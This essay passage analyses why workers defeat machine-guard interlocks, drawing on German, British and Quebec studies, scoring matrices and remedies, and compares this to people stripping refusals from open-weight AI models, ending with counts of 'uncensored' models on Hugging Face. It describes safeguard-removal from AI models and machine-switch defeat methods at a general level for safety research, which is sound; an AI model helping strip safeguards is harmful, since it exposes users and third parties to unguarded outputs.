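British research using a different method found much the same reasons. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* summarises its laboratory's study of computer-controlled machine tools. The researchers interviewed operatives, supervisors and managers at a few small and medium-sized firms. Both managers and shop-floor staff considered defeating interlocks the norm. Workers commonly did it when setting up the machine, test-running a new program, clearing away cuttings or removing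 rough edges from parts. HSE cautions that the results may not hold for British engineering as a whole.

Procter's *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* gives more of the interviewees' reasons. Operators complained of a poor view, especially while setting up and proving programs, and said swarf soon marked the clear panels. Some workpieces were too large or awkward to fit behind the guard. Other operators wanted to clear swarf without stopping the machine, or to deburr one part of a workpiece while the machine cut another. Procter runs a company that makes guards and so has a commercial interest in better ones, but these complaints closely match the German operators' answers.

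In the interviews, operatives generally knew the hazards but believed that their experience protected them, because they knew to keep their distance and run the machine slowly. They thought warning signs were useful only for apprentices. This differs from the German account, in which the worker stops thinking about the danger. An operator who keeps a safe distance is still thinking about it, but has replaced the manufacturer's precaution with a personal one. Some interviewees thought that guards were there to protect machine designers, who wanted to claim compliance with the rules.

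HSE sorts the influences on workers into predisposing, enabling and reinforcing ones. Health researchers use the same labels for what a person already believes, what makes an action possible, and what follows it. If HSE means the same by them, a worker's confidence in their own experience would be predisposing, a switch that accepts a dummy actuator would be enabling, and the time saved by defeating the guard would be reinforcing.

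*Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery* (Haghighi, 2020) lists 72 possible reasons for defeating safeguards, drawn from earlier publications, and groups them under ergonomics, productivity, the machine or its safeguards, behaviour and corporate climate. According to *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020), the reasons mentioned most often include tasks that are impossible without defeating the safeguard, poor visibility, unreliable safeguards, disruption of the work and a lack of commitment from management. However, a reason mentioned in many publications does not necessarily cause many defeats, and several of the publications draw on the same German study.

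### Habit or circumstance?

Specialists in human error call a deliberate departure from a safety rule a violation, and they distinguish several kinds. In a situational violation, the circumstances of the job, such as time pressure or unsuitable equipment, push someone to break the rule. A violation is routine when breaking the rule has become a group's normal way of working. Better equipment should remove the reason for a situational violation but may not stop a routine one.

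One defeat can be both situational and routine, as the machining centre shows. The operator needed an open door and a fast cutter to find the zero point, which makes the defeat situational. Leaving the actuator in the switch for the rest of the job looks routine. Workers defeated many guards for one task and never restored them, which suggests that this is common, but no one followed a machine over time to see whether, or when, a situational defeat became routine.

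Evidence from enforcement is just as ambiguous. *Machinery interlock standard changes* (Dyson, 2015) reports HSE's experience that defeat often recurs in the same organisations, and cites anecdotal evidence that operatives may continue even after enforcement action. Habit would explain this, but so would a machine that still gives operators the same reason to defeat the guard. For example, removing a spare actuator does not improve the operator's view of the cutter.

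A better test would give workers a safe way to do the job and check whether they still defeated the guard. The 40 machines that had a safe solution in automatic mode come closest to this, and workers had defeated those guards too. Habit might explain this, but on at least 12 of these machines the safeguard still slowed the work or blocked the view, so workers still had their original reason to defeat it.

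## Does defeat rise with inconvenience?

Workers probably defeat a guard more often the more it hinders them, but how much more often is unknown. The German accident insurers have published a stronger claim, that the probability of defeat is directly proportional to what the worker gains, but the research they cite could not have shown this. Later surveys and a small Canadian study support the idea that defeat becomes more likely as the gain grows, but they don't measure by how much.

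If people remove refusals from AI models for the same reason that workers defeat guards, a developer who halves over-refusal can expect less removal, but the factory evidence gives no figure for how much less.

### The claim and its source

The claim comes from DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) (roughly, "The incentive to defeat safeguards on machines"), a six-page note that Apfeld wrote to accompany a scoring method. It lists seven relationships and attributes them to the 2006 study. One is that the probability that someone will bypass an unsuitable safeguard is "directly proportional" to the benefit of doing so. Others are less exact. For example, safeguards that don't hinder the work usually stay in use, and defeat is unavoidable if the designer forgot a task such as setting up the machine, because nobody could run it otherwise.

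Taken literally, proportionality means that doubling the benefit of defeating a guard doubles the probability that workers defeat it. If they defeat 20% of the guards that delay them 10 seconds per opening, they would defeat 40% of those that delay them 20 seconds and 120% of those that delay them 60 seconds. The last figure is impossible, so the relationship has to flatten somewhere, even if it holds for short delays.

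Checking this requires the rate of defeat at several levels of benefit, which the 2006 study doesn't have. Its detailed sample included only defeated machines, so the rate of defeat there is 100% whether a guard adds a second to the job or makes the job impossible. Nobody asked the 940 people who answered the short questionnaire how the rate changes as guards become more inconvenient.

Older research has the same limitation. Apfeld and colleagues cite studies of 60 accidents in which interruptions and physically awkward work led to the defeat of a guard. Those studies used accident reports, so they covered only cases in which someone had been hurt.

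"Directly proportional" is probably a loose way of saying "rises with". DGUV is more cautious elsewhere. Its 2021 information sheet assumes that people usually defeat safeguards only when the operator sees an advantage in doing so. DGUV's *Neue App* (2019), which announces software for the scoring method, treats even the slightest advantage as a sign of an incentive. These statements describe a threshold of benefit, below which there is little defeat and above which there may be some. A threshold is easier to believe than a proportional relationship but less useful, because nearly every guard slows somebody down by a second or two and so would pass it.

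### Scoring a lathe

The scoring method is a matrix for designers, buyers and users of machines. For each safeguard, the assessor lists the tasks that occur during the machine's life, one per row. Someone who knows the machine then says what advantages defeating the safeguard would bring for each task.

Before rating the advantages, the assessor checks that the operating mode is permitted for the task. Some machines have a "process observation" mode that runs with few protective measures, and using it for any other purpose counts as defeat. The assessor also checks that the task is possible without defeating the safeguard. If either check fails, the incentive to defeat is "high" and there is no point in rating the advantages.

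If both checks succeed, the operator imagines the safeguard is absent and rates each possible benefit, typically faster work or a better view, as 0 (none), + (slight) or ++ (significant). The incentive is "low" if every rating is 0 and "present" if at least one is + or ++.

The computer-controlled lathe from the 2006 study is an example of this. With its door open, it runs too slowly for smoothing with emery cloth or scraping drilled holes. The ratings for the other three tasks are illustrative.

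| Task | Mode permitted? | Possible without defeat? | Faster work | Better view | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a finished program | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | low |
| Loading the next workpiece | yes | yes | + | 0 | present |
| Test-running a new program | yes | yes | + | ++ | present |
| Smoothing with emery cloth | yes | no | | | high |
| Scraping the edge of a drilled hole | yes | no | | | high |

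DGUV tells the assessor to rate the door by its worst row, not an average, because a worker who defeats the door switch for the emery cloth may leave it defeated for everything else. The door's rating is therefore "high", which in DGUV's view means that the machine is unsafe and should not carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules.

If the manufacturer added a safe mode for the emery-cloth work and the scraping, the rating would drop to "present". Fitting a clearer window would reduce the ++ for a better view to a +, but the rating would stay the same.

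If defeat were proportional to benefit, the difference between a slight benefit (+) and a significant one (++) should matter a great deal, yet a single + produces the same result as a whole row of ++. "High" means that the task is impossible with the safeguard in place, or that workers do it in a mode not meant for it, rather than that the benefit is large. The matrix would work equally well if defeat rose with benefit but not proportionally.

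Where the rating is "present", DGUV acknowledges that the matrix alone cannot predict whether anyone will defeat the safeguard, because that also depends on how much the restriction bothers individual workers and on what the company tolerates. Where workers defeat a safeguard rated "low", DGUV looks for the cause outside the machine's design. Both points are reasonable, but together they mean that almost no pattern of defeat could count against the theory. If workers leave an annoying guard in place, a strict employer could be the explanation, and if they defeat one that causes little inconvenience, the employer may be lax.

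The matrix is a sensible checklist, because a designer can use it to find the tasks in which a guard gets in the way without knowing how steeply defeat rises with inconvenience. Using it requires the designer to go through every task with someone who knows the work, which the makers of many of the 202 machines had evidently not done. The ISO standard on interlocks now includes the matrix, and DGUV's *MaSeM*, a free web version, covers machines with several safeguards and produces a report.

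### A trial in four companies

Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah built a related tool for machines already in use, and *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* reports how it did in practice. Five safety practitioners applied it to 18 machines and 37 activities at four Quebec manufacturers with 60 to 700 employees each.

The tool covers more than inconvenience because it uses Haghighi's list of 72 possible reasons for defeat. For each safeguard and activity, the practitioner marks the reasons that apply and rates the effect of each as slight or significant. A spreadsheet then returns a "probability of bypassing" on a scale from low to high.

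Before marking any reasons for bypassing a safeguard, the practitioner has to state whether workers already bypass it. If they do, the spreadsheet returns "high" when at least half of the marked reasons have a significant effect, and "significant" when fewer do. If they don't, it returns "moderate" when there is any reason to bypass the safeguard and "low" when there is none. "Probability" is the wrong word for this result, because a safeguard can't receive either of the top two ratings until someone has defeated it.

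The practitioners answered yes to 18 of the 22 questions on which they gave a clear answer, which the researchers report as 82% satisfaction with the tool. All four companies called the probability levels accurate. One favourable comment was that the tool had returned "high" for the company's own cases of bypassing, but it could not have given that rating to an intact safeguard. The answers show that safety staff find the tool usable, but not whether it predicts defeat.

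After the trial, the researchers changed the layout because users had been reading the reasons sideways. They also added a detailed explanation of each reason and reworded some, including two about freedom and flow of movement that users had found hard to tell apart. None of the changes they describe affected the calculation.

The practitioners' raw entries are more informative than the ratings. For each of five machines, they assessed the same safeguard during several activities, and workers bypassed it during only one of those activities. These comparisons are useful because the task changes while the safeguard and the employer stay the same. The table shows how many reasons the practitioner marked for each activity.

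| Machine and safeguard | Activity with bypassing | Activities without bypassing |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge conveyor, interlocked enclosure | clearing jams: 45 | preventive maintenance: 28; weekly cleaning: 22 |
| Large press, interlocking key | inspection and troubleshooting: 47 | preventive maintenance: 40 |
| Wrapping machine, light curtain | wrapping: 41 | preventive maintenance: 24; cleaning: 21 |
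| Small bag press, interlocked gate | troubleshooting: 42 | daily maintenance: 33; normal operation: 24 |
| Wire-drawing machine, interlocked guard | dismantling, adjustment or cleaning: 29 | pulling in a new wire: 29; inspecting the wire: 24; welding and grinding: 20 |

On the first four machines, the activity with the longest list of reasons is the one during which workers bypassed the safeguard. This is clearest for the wrapping machine, whose practitioner marked convenience, saved time and slower work for the wrapping itself and for neither of the other activities. The wire-drawing machine fits less well, since workers left the guard alone while pulling in a new wire, even though that activity has as many reasons as dismantling the machine.

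This is the closest the factory evidence comes to a controlled comparison, and it favours the idea that defeat rises with inconvenience, but it is weak. The practitioners knew where workers bypassed the safeguard before they marked any reasons, so they may have looked harder for reasons in those cases. The first four machines belong to one horticultural company, where one person filled in all the entries. The lists also include reasons other than inconvenience, such as poor supervision, and a simple count doesn't reflect how strong each reason is.

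The number of reasons for bypassing a guard does not predict bypassing when companies are compared. At a paper company, workers bypassed guards during all eight activities assessed. For six of these, the practitioner marked only two reasons, that the job required removing the guard and that bypassing it was convenient. At the steel company with the wire-drawing machine, 29 marked reasons did not lead to bypassing. Perhaps one real necessity outweighs many irritations, or perhaps some practitioners mark boxes more freely than others.

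### Which guards and which tasks

If inconvenience drives defeat, workers should defeat the most obstructive kinds of safeguard most often. In the 2020 to 2022 survey, DGUV asked how often workers defeat each kind. Of the respondents, 45.4% said workers defeat movable guards frequently or permanently. The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for protective devices such as light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats.

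DGUV attributes the low figure for protective devices to people generally finding them less of a hindrance. This is plausible, because a light barrier has no door to open and close and doesn't block the view.

However, these figures are shares of respondents, not of safeguards. In a workshop with 20 interlocked doors and one light barrier, the safety officer has far more chances to come across a defeated door, even if workers defeat both kinds at the same rate. The inspections for the 2006 study have the same problem, because nobody counted how many safeguards of each kind the factories had. Of 279 entries for defeated safeguards, 148 were for movable guards and 101 for fixed ones, while light barriers and two-hand controls hardly appeared.

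Fixed guards are a problem for the theory. Getting past one takes much longer than opening a door, so if the theory is right, workers should defeat fixed guards the most. Probably the total delay over a shift matters more than the delay per access, and designers mostly put fixed guards where workers seldom need to reach. If so, a test of the theory would have to record how often workers need to get past each guard, which neither German survey did.

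The evidence on tasks suggests the same answer as the evidence on guards, and it has similar gaps. Respondents to the later survey named fault clearance most often (63.3%). Workers in Quebec also bypassed safeguards while clearing jams, troubleshooting and making adjustments.

Tasks ranked differently in the inspections of the 202 machines. Inspectors made 514 entries for the tasks and modes affected by defeat. Setting up and adjusting accounted for 19.7% of these entries, and clearing faults in the flow of work accounted for 6.2%. Inspectors may have missed many defeats that lasted only as long as a jam, or jams may come to mind first when someone fills in a survey. Either way, the ranking is too unstable to estimate a task's rate of defeat from its inconvenience.

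### Inconvenience or ease?

Workers may also defeat a guard simply because it is easy to do. The most inconvenient safeguards are often the easiest to defeat, so it is hard to tell how much inconvenience and ease each contribute.

An interlocked door with a separate actuator may stop the work dozens of times in a shift, and a worker can defeat it with just a screwdriver. According to Apfeld and colleagues, the switches are usually within easy reach, with no more than four screws holding the switch and normally two holding the actuator. At least 48 of the 92 defeated switches in their sample were of this type. Apfeld and colleagues also note that protective devices such as light curtains don't interrupt the work and that people usually can't defeat them by simple means. The low figure for protective devices therefore fits an explanation based on ease of defeat just as well as DGUV's explanation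 based on hindrance.

Defeating a guard took only 12 minutes on average, so the amount of inconvenience may hardly matter. If a guard adds 40 seconds to each opening, defeating it recovers those 12 minutes after 18 openings. If it adds five seconds, that takes 144 openings, which a busy machine might reach within a week or two. Although the first guard causes eight times the delay, defeating either one saves time over the life of the machine. Workers who considered only time would therefore defeat nearly every guard that slowed them down, and the defeat rate would jump at a small delay and then stay roughly level.

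Most workers evidently don't reason that way. If they did, more guards would be defeated than even the highest estimates suggest. Some workers fear getting hurt or caught, and some want to follow the rules. If workers differ in how much inconvenience they tolerate, the share who defeat a guard should rise gradually as the guard becomes more inconvenient. The shape of that rise depends on how tolerance varies among workers, and there is no reason to expect a straight line.

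A few defeats in the 2006 study took up to three hours, much longer than the average. Ease alone is unlikely to explain why anyone would spend that long on a guard. The existing sample could be used to test whether workers weigh the benefit of a defeat against the effort. If they do, the guards that took hours to defeat should be the ones that hindered the work most.

The trial in Quebec helps to separate ease from inconvenience. Among the 20 activities in which workers bypassed safeguards, practitioners marked convenience as a reason for 18, a need to remove the safeguard for 17, and "easily disabled" and the availability of the necessary tools or keys for 11 each. But on the four machines at the horticultural company, the practitioner marked the last two reasons for every activity in the table, including those during which workers left the safeguard alone. Ease was the same across those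 activities, so it can't explain why workers bypassed the safeguard for some and not others. It may well explain why they were able to bypass safeguards that annoyed them.

With open-weight models the effort can be even smaller, since an adopter only has to download a copy that a producer has already stripped of its safeguards. If low effort alone were enough to make people remove safeguards, reducing over-refusal would do little to reduce removal. The factory evidence suggests that it isn't enough, but that evidence comes mainly from four machines and one practitioner.

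Defeat doesn't always require inconvenience either. On the 40 German machines whose guards workers defeated in automatic mode, the workers had a safe way to do the job. Five of these machines were presses, for which Apfeld and colleagues found no complaint that stood out. Workers may have defeated some of the presses' guards for one job long before and forgotten about them, or managers may have tolerated the defeat. In either case, an investigator would learn little from the present level of inconvenience.

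### Did stricter rules provoke defeat?

On this theory, rules that make machines more awkward to use should lead to more defeat. Apfeld and colleagues suspect this happened in Germany after 1995, when manufacturers enclosed their machines to comply with the EU's machinery directive and workers defeated the guards that got in their way.

If this is true, it would be a useful natural experiment, because the rules changed for every manufacturer at once. But the only evidence is that 58% of the defeated machines whose age was known dated from 1995 or later, and the meaning of that figure depends on how long firms keep their machines.

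The 2011 note on the matrix mentions a working life of perhaps 20 or 30 years. If firms buy machines at a steady rate and keep each one for 20 years, about half of the machines in use in 2004 would have been ten years old or less, so 58% would be only slightly more than expected. If they keep each one for 30 years, about a third would have been that new, and 58% would be far more than expected. Nobody can say which is closer to the truth without knowing the ages of the machines with working guards.

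Even a large excess could have other explanations. An old lathe may have no interlocked door to defeat, whereas a new machining centre has several. Firms probably also run their newest machines hardest, which gives workers more occasions to open the doors. A fairer test would compare machines of the same type built shortly before and shortly after 1995, and count both the working and the defeated guards on them. Without that comparison, the story about walled-up machines can't be used as evidence for a link between inconvenience and defeat, because it assumes the link.

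### How to measure the curve

A modest study could improve on the present evidence. Operators of the 202 machines rated how much the defeated guard had hindered them, and researchers could ask the same questions of operators whose guards still work. If more inconvenient guards are defeated more often, the defeated guards should be rated a greater hindrance than the working ones.

The gap between the scores would also give a first idea of how steeply defeat rises with inconvenience. For example, half of all guards might add ten seconds per opening and the other half 30, for an average of 20. If the rate of defeat were strictly proportional to the delay, workers would defeat three 30-second guards for every ten-second one, and the defeated guards would average 25 seconds. If the delay made no difference, they would average 20 seconds, the same as all guards.

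Changing a guard and counting defeats before and after would be better still, as long as the change made the guard no easier or harder to defeat. None of the German or Canadian studies did this.

To meet federal rules, carmakers fitted most 1974-model cars sold in the United States with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. It was inconvenient, and even a bag of shopping on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Many drivers disconnected the interlock or buckled the belt behind their backs, and before the end of 1974 Congress had barred regulators from requiring it.

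The episode shows that people will defeat an interlock that protects their own lives even when no employer is pressing them to work faster. It is less helpful for measuring how defeat changes with inconvenience. Since drivers all had much the same device, the overall share who disconnected it reflects roughly one level of inconvenience. Comparing drivers who started their cars twice a day with delivery drivers who started theirs 50 times would come closer to showing the relationship.

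## What reduces defeat?

The best way to stop workers from defeating guards is probably to give them a safe way to do the job. Coded switches, hidden mountings and monitoring can also help, but a worker who still has a reason to defeat the guard may find another way. Developers of open-weight models face a similar choice between making refusals less of a nuisance and making them harder to remove.

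This ranking rests on experts' judgement and manufacturers' experience, because none of the German studies counted defeats before and after a remedy. The closest they come is a remark by Bornemann, an engineer at Deckel Maho, which makes machining centres. In a chapter of the 2006 report, *Anmerkungen zu den Ergebnissen der Studie aus Sicht der Industrie* (roughly, "Industry's comments on the study's results"), Bornemann writes that defeat has become rare on machines with a special mode for watching the work with the door open.

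### The order of remedies

ISO's standard on interlocks puts the remedies in order. The designer starts with basic measures, such as fixing the switch and its actuator firmly so that they stay aligned. The designer then checks whether anyone would have a motive to defeat the interlock, for example with the incentive matrix, and if so changes the machine to remove or reduce that motive. If any motive remains, the last step is to add measures that make defeat harder or detect it.

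The basic measures matter because a badly fitted interlock can itself give workers a motive to defeat it. Adams and Schmidt, of the switch makers Elan and Schmersal, write in the same chapter as Bornemann and give the example of a sagging guard door. The actuator no longer fits into the switch, so the machine stops even though the door is shut. If this happens often, workers are more likely to bypass the switch. A stiffer door would help, as would a switch that tolerates some misalignment or warns of it early.

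Apfeld explains why removing the motive for defeat comes before making defeat harder. If hiding the switch keeps a worker from using a spare actuator, the worker can still have the interlock bypassed in the control cabinet or the safety software. This takes more effort and perhaps an electrician's help, but Apfeld expects the worker to get that help eventually.

The 2006 study can't test this prediction, because most of the machines had switches that were easy to defeat and few workers needed a harder method.

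### Making the guard less of a nuisance

Some guard doors stay locked for a fixed time after the machine receives a stop command. The designer has to set the timer for the slowest possible stop, so workers often have to wait after the machine has stopped. Adams and Schmidt recommend a standstill monitor, which detects the dangerous movement itself and can release the door sooner while still protecting the worker.

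Dieterle and Koch of SICK, which makes light curtains, describe a machine whose light curtain was too short. A metal barrier kept people from reaching over the beams, but it got in the way of tool changes, so someone sawed part of it out. Dieterle and Koch say a taller light curtain would have made the barrier unnecessary.

Light curtains could replace some guards, but Apfeld and colleagues point out that some fixed guards also stop parts that fly out of the machine, which light curtains can't do. Some firms think light curtains and camera systems cost too much for a small hazard.

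Sometimes the designer can remove the task instead of changing the guard. At Audi's Neckarsulm plant, workers on hand-fed presses used to put a dummy plug into the rear barrier's switch so they could clear scrap from behind the press without stopping production. Audi's safety manager, Kumm, says this no longer happens on the automated presses, which run more reliably. Audi replaced the whole press, so we can't tell from this rough before-and-after comparison how much any one change contributed.

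More reliable machines could save a lot of time. For the defeated machines in the 2006 study, respondents estimated that clearing a fault would take 59% longer on average without the defeat. The 68 estimates ranged from no extra time to 600%, so a few high estimates may account for much of the average. If a machine jammed half as often, the total extra time would halve without any change to the guard.

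### Process observation: working with the door open

Some jobs can't be done with the guard closed, and process-observation mode is the clearest attempt to make them safer without defeating the guard. Guards normally keep people out of an automatic machine's working space. DGUV's *Prozessbeobachtung in der Fertigung* (2023) allows a few exceptions, such as setting up, manual operation and process observation. In DGUV's description, process-observation mode lets someone temporarily watch an automatic process with the guards open, under additional safety measures. Designers can use a decision process and nine criteria to decide whether a machine should have this mode.

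In process observation, also called mode 4, a machining centre keeps running while the operator watches. The older open-door mode requires the operator to hold down a button to keep the machine running.

A special mode that doesn't require holding down a button is useful when the operator would otherwise have to hold it for an unreasonably long time, or has no hand free. For example, a lathe operator who smooths a part with an emery board holds the board with both hands. Apfeld and colleagues thought a special mode could make this job safe enough if it limited the lathe's movements and the firm added rules for using the mode.

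In mode 4, other protection has to replace the closed door. On Deckel Maho's machines, the control system monitors and limits the speed of the spindle and the moving axes. It also switches off automatic tool and pallet changes, so the tool changer cannot suddenly swing towards the operator. These measures replace only part of the door's protection, because the cutter is still turning within reach and chips can still fly out through the opening.

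The mode has its own key switch, and Bornemann says only specialists with specific training should have access. Meissner, the foundry tooling maker, trains its employees in both open-door modes. Its safety officer, Schuhmann, says employees should use them only when the job leaves no alternative, and then at the lowest possible speeds and feeds.

Apfeld and colleagues are equally strict about mode 4, which a firm may use only if it shows that the mode is unavoidable, for instance because part of the workpiece hides the cutter. When the firm with the large moulds wanted mode 4, the researchers replied that the firm first had to try a camera or the mode with the button, since both were less dangerous. But the mode with the button would help only if it let the cutter turn fast enough not to break.

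Deckel Maho's experience suggests that process observation mode reduces defeat. Bornemann reports that customers bypass the safeguards on machines without suitable modes, but hardly ever on machines with process observation. Schuhmann likewise says that the occasional defeats at Meissner happen on enclosed milling machines that lack the two open-door modes. Neither gives figures. Deckel Maho sells the mode as an option, so the customers who order it may already be more careful than others.

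Safety may also improve less than a fall in defeat suggests. An operator in mode 4 can work with the door open without defeating anything, so the number of bypassed switches could fall even if people spent just as long near a moving cutter. Apfeld and colleagues found that firms often misuse the mode. They warn that without discipline and thorough training, it quickly becomes the only mode anyone uses, even for jobs the operator could do with the door shut. They therefore reject it as a general solution.

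Bornemann concedes that the manufacturer cannot prevent this misuse and that customers are reluctant to take responsibility for it, but still considers the mode safer than a bypassed machine. That is plausible, because a bypassed door switch allows every movement at full speed. Workers would be safer if they used mode 4 only for the hour a week when they would otherwise have defeated the guard, but they might be in more danger than before if they also used it for the other 39 hours.

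### Making defeat harder

The 2006 study recorded how people had defeated the position switches on guards, which gives a rough idea of what each technical measure could prevent. The first two columns of the table come from Apfeld and colleagues, and the third follows from how the measures work.

| What people did | Share of all recorded methods | Measure that would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewed the actuator and left it in the switch | 31.7% | permanent fasteners |
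| Used another object as an actuator | 18.3% | coded actuator |
| Removed the switch from its mounting | 16.7% | permanent fasteners |
| Used a spare actuator | 6.4% | coded actuator |

An electronically coded actuator carries its code in a small transponder. The switch reads the code without contact, so a piece of metal has no effect.

But Rothenburg and Rupp, of the switch maker Euchner, admit that a worker can still defeat a coded switch by unscrewing its matching actuator and fixing it to the switch. On these figures, coding alone would have blocked about a quarter of the recorded methods, and permanent fasteners alone about half.

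Permanent fasteners include rivets, welds, glue and one-way screws, which a screwdriver can tighten but not loosen. Apfeld complains that switch makers supply one-way screws with their products but machine makers don't use them. Machine makers have a practical reason not to, because anything that keeps a worker from removing a switch also hinders the fitter who has to replace a broken one.

Concealed mounting puts the switch or its actuator where it is hard to reach, such as behind a cover or inside a rail. It could hinder all four methods in the table, but it makes assembly and maintenance harder. Another option is a hinge switch, which sits in the door's hinge with its moving parts sealed inside the housing, so there is no loose actuator that someone could use to bypass it.

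The table shows which methods people chose when easy ones were available, not how many would have given up if the easy ones had not worked. Some would probably have bypassed the switch in the control cabinet instead, and Dieterle and Koch ask whether that is more dangerous. A colleague may notice an actuator hanging from a switch, but nobody at the machine can see a wire inside a closed cabinet. People are also less likely to remove a bypass at the end of the job if it took an electrician an hour to install. Switches that are harder to defeat could therefore lead to fewer bypasses, but those that remain could be more permanent and harder to spot.

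### Detecting defeat

A machine's control system can sometimes detect defeat from the pattern of signals it receives. If a worker has to open a door to load each new part, but the door switch still signals "closed" throughout the loading, the control system can refuse to start the next cycle. Similarly, a light barrier that nobody ever interrupts may have a gap that people reach through. Apfeld notes that an ordinary industrial controller can do this check, and most machines already have one.

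The check works best on repetitive jobs. A machine that spends five hours on a single mould has no regular pattern of door openings, so its control system could not predict the next one. The check also depends on workers being unable to change that part of the program, since otherwise they could switch the check off.

Detecting defeat reduces what workers gain from it. One of Schmersal's magnetic door locks blocks the machine for ten minutes if someone forces the locked door open. If defeating the lock saves 20 seconds per opening, one ten-minute stop cancels the time saved over 30 openings. Apfeld expects such interruptions to stop most people from trying again. But they would also give workers a new reason to resent the safeguard, particularly if it raised false alarms.

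Regular inspections are a simpler form of detection. SICK inspects machines for its customers. In a sample of its repeat inspections, 52% passed outright, 33% passed with conditions and 15% failed. Dieterle and Koch conclude that a safe state does not last. Their figures cover every kind of fault, including bad wiring, so they don't show how many machines had defeated safeguards.

### Managers, buyers and training

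Managers can make defeat less acceptable, but firms disagree about whether to punish it. Audi does not punish it, and Kumm says that employees must know they will suffer no disadvantage if they describe a defeat, because the firm wants to find and fix the cause. Meissner confiscates the device used, usually a homemade door contact, and threatens consequences under employment law for a second offence. According to Rothenburg and Rupp, some other firms severely punish the use of spare actuators.

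Punishment may deter some defeat, but it also gives workers a reason to hide it, so the firm doesn't find out that the machine has a fault. Audi's approach seems better where the machine obstructs the work, and Meissner's where the worker ignored a safe method that was available on the machine. Nobody has compared how often defeat happens under the two policies.

Buyers can help prevent defeat before the machine arrives. Apfeld warns that a firm that buys an unsuitable machine may face 20 or 30 years of defeat. A CE mark is not enough to show that a machine is suitable, since 75% of the defeated machines in the 2006 study carried one. Apfeld and colleagues recommend that the firm and its operators interview competing manufacturers. The firm should also list every manual intervention in its specification, so that suppliers have to explain how a worker can do each one safely.

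Audi's purchasing teams include production staff, and its internal standards record lessons from earlier defeats. Meissner involves operators only to a limited extent, although the supervisors who help choose its machines are mostly former operators. In the 2020–2022 survey, 56.3% of respondents said their companies considered defeat when buying machines, and 22.6% said theirs did not.

Training is more common. In the same survey, 59.9% of respondents said their companies regularly covered defeat in training or instruction, 30.2% said rarely and 9.8% said never. The content of the training probably matters more than its frequency. The British interviews suggest that experienced operators already know the hazards, so another warning may achieve little. Bornemann recommends teaching operators when to use each mode, why, and what dangers remain. This would help only on machines that have a suitable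 mode.

### What safety staff favour

The survey of 2020 to 2022 also asked respondents which measures do most to prevent defeat. They could choose more than one, and DGUV reports these shares:

| Measure | Respondents in favour |
|---|---|
| Intelligent safeguards | 72.4% |
| Clear commitment by management | 66.9% |
| Safeguards that are harder to defeat | 53.5% |
| Tougher action by management after a defeat | 48.8% |
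| More regular safety instruction | 43.8% |
| Safeguards that are easier to operate | 41.5% |
| Machine briefings | 36.8% |
| Machines that need less maintenance | 29.3% |

These opinions don't show that any of the measures works. The most popular answer, "intelligent safeguards", is also ambiguous. It covers both cameras that can tell a person from a machine, which might get in the way less, and control systems that detect when a guard has been defeated. Someone who ticked it could have wanted a more convenient guard or a stricter one.

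More respondents wanted safeguards that are harder to defeat than wanted ones that are easier to operate, the reverse of ISO's order. Most respondents were safety professionals, who deal with defeated guards but don't work behind them all day. Asked what should change on the defeated machines, about 18% of respondents to the 2006 study wanted a better view of the process, 13% wanted a new operating mode, and 32% had no concrete suggestion.

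To test a remedy properly, researchers would need to count defeats before and after the change, on both the changed machines and similar unchanged ones. For process observation, they would also need to record how long people worked with the door open. The German and Swiss campaigns against defeat and American machine-guarding programmes are the obvious places to look for such counts, since they reached many firms.

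### Industry's objections

Manufacturers complain that the rules are too demanding. The EU's machinery directive requires a machine to be safe in every intended use, while customers want precise parts at a competitive price. Bornemann compares meeting both demands to squaring the circle. But Apfeld and colleagues say that the necessary components are already on the market and that many solutions are almost trivial. In their own example of the large moulds, however, every solution they considered had a drawback.

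Rothenburg and Rupp object to the general design standard, which ranks a machine's safety first, function second and ease of use third. They think this ranking is counterproductive because workers defeat safeguards to correct it. They have a point, but designers can act on it without putting safety second. A safeguard that workers switch off protects nobody, so a designer who puts safety first already has good reason to make the safeguard easy to use.

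Switch makers disagree about whether defeat-resistant switches cost more. Rothenburg and Rupp say that electronically coded switches are expensive, partly because they meet the highest safety category even where a lower one would do. Adams and Schmidt say that many of the most defeat-resistant products cost no more than ordinary ones, but that customers rarely order them, for logistical reasons. One reason may be that a firm with individually coded switches can't keep one standard spare for all its machines.

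Apfeld and colleagues respond that suppliers should offer the necessary safety functions at reasonable prices, and that buyers should count the cost of accidents and lost production as well as the purchase price. Neither side gives figures, so it is unclear how often the safer machine would pay for itself.

Schuhmann doubts that better safety devices would help, because a determined employee can defeat any of them. Meissner therefore recommends nothing further for the companies that make the devices, but it does recommend that machine manufacturers provide something like the two open-door modes on every enclosed milling machine.

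## How often are safeguards removed from open-weight models?

People have published thousands of safety-stripped models, but nobody knows what share of the open-weight models in use have lost their safeguards. Download figures suggest a share well below those that German respondents estimated for machines (27%) and machine safeguards (37%). But downloads are a poor measure of use, and people who strip a model for themselves leave no trace. There is better evidence on how effort affects removal. When a new tool made removal much easier in late 2025, people began to publish many more stripped models.

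### Three counts

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, where anyone can upload one. Each upload has its own page, called a repository, with the model's files, name, tags and often a description.

Testing every model for refusals is impractical. The site held about 700,000 models in mid-2024, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), and each takes at least ten minutes to install. One computer would need more than 13 years just to install them all. Researchers therefore search the models' labels and test a small sample.

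*Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay", and kept only models that generate text. By 9 September 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories belonging to 1,303 accounts.

Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 candidate models, mostly by searching for 15 similar terms. They then trained a classifier to use each model's description and the models it was made from, since a model made from one without safeguards probably has none either. The classifier flagged 11,598 models.

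The paper's figures don't show how often safeguards are removed. It describes the 11,598 models its classifier flagged as being out of more than 700,000, which would be 1.7%, but the classifier examined only 17,104 candidates, and the 700,000 is a year older than the count. The classifier flagged 68% of the candidates, but most of them were found because their pages contained a word like "uncensored".

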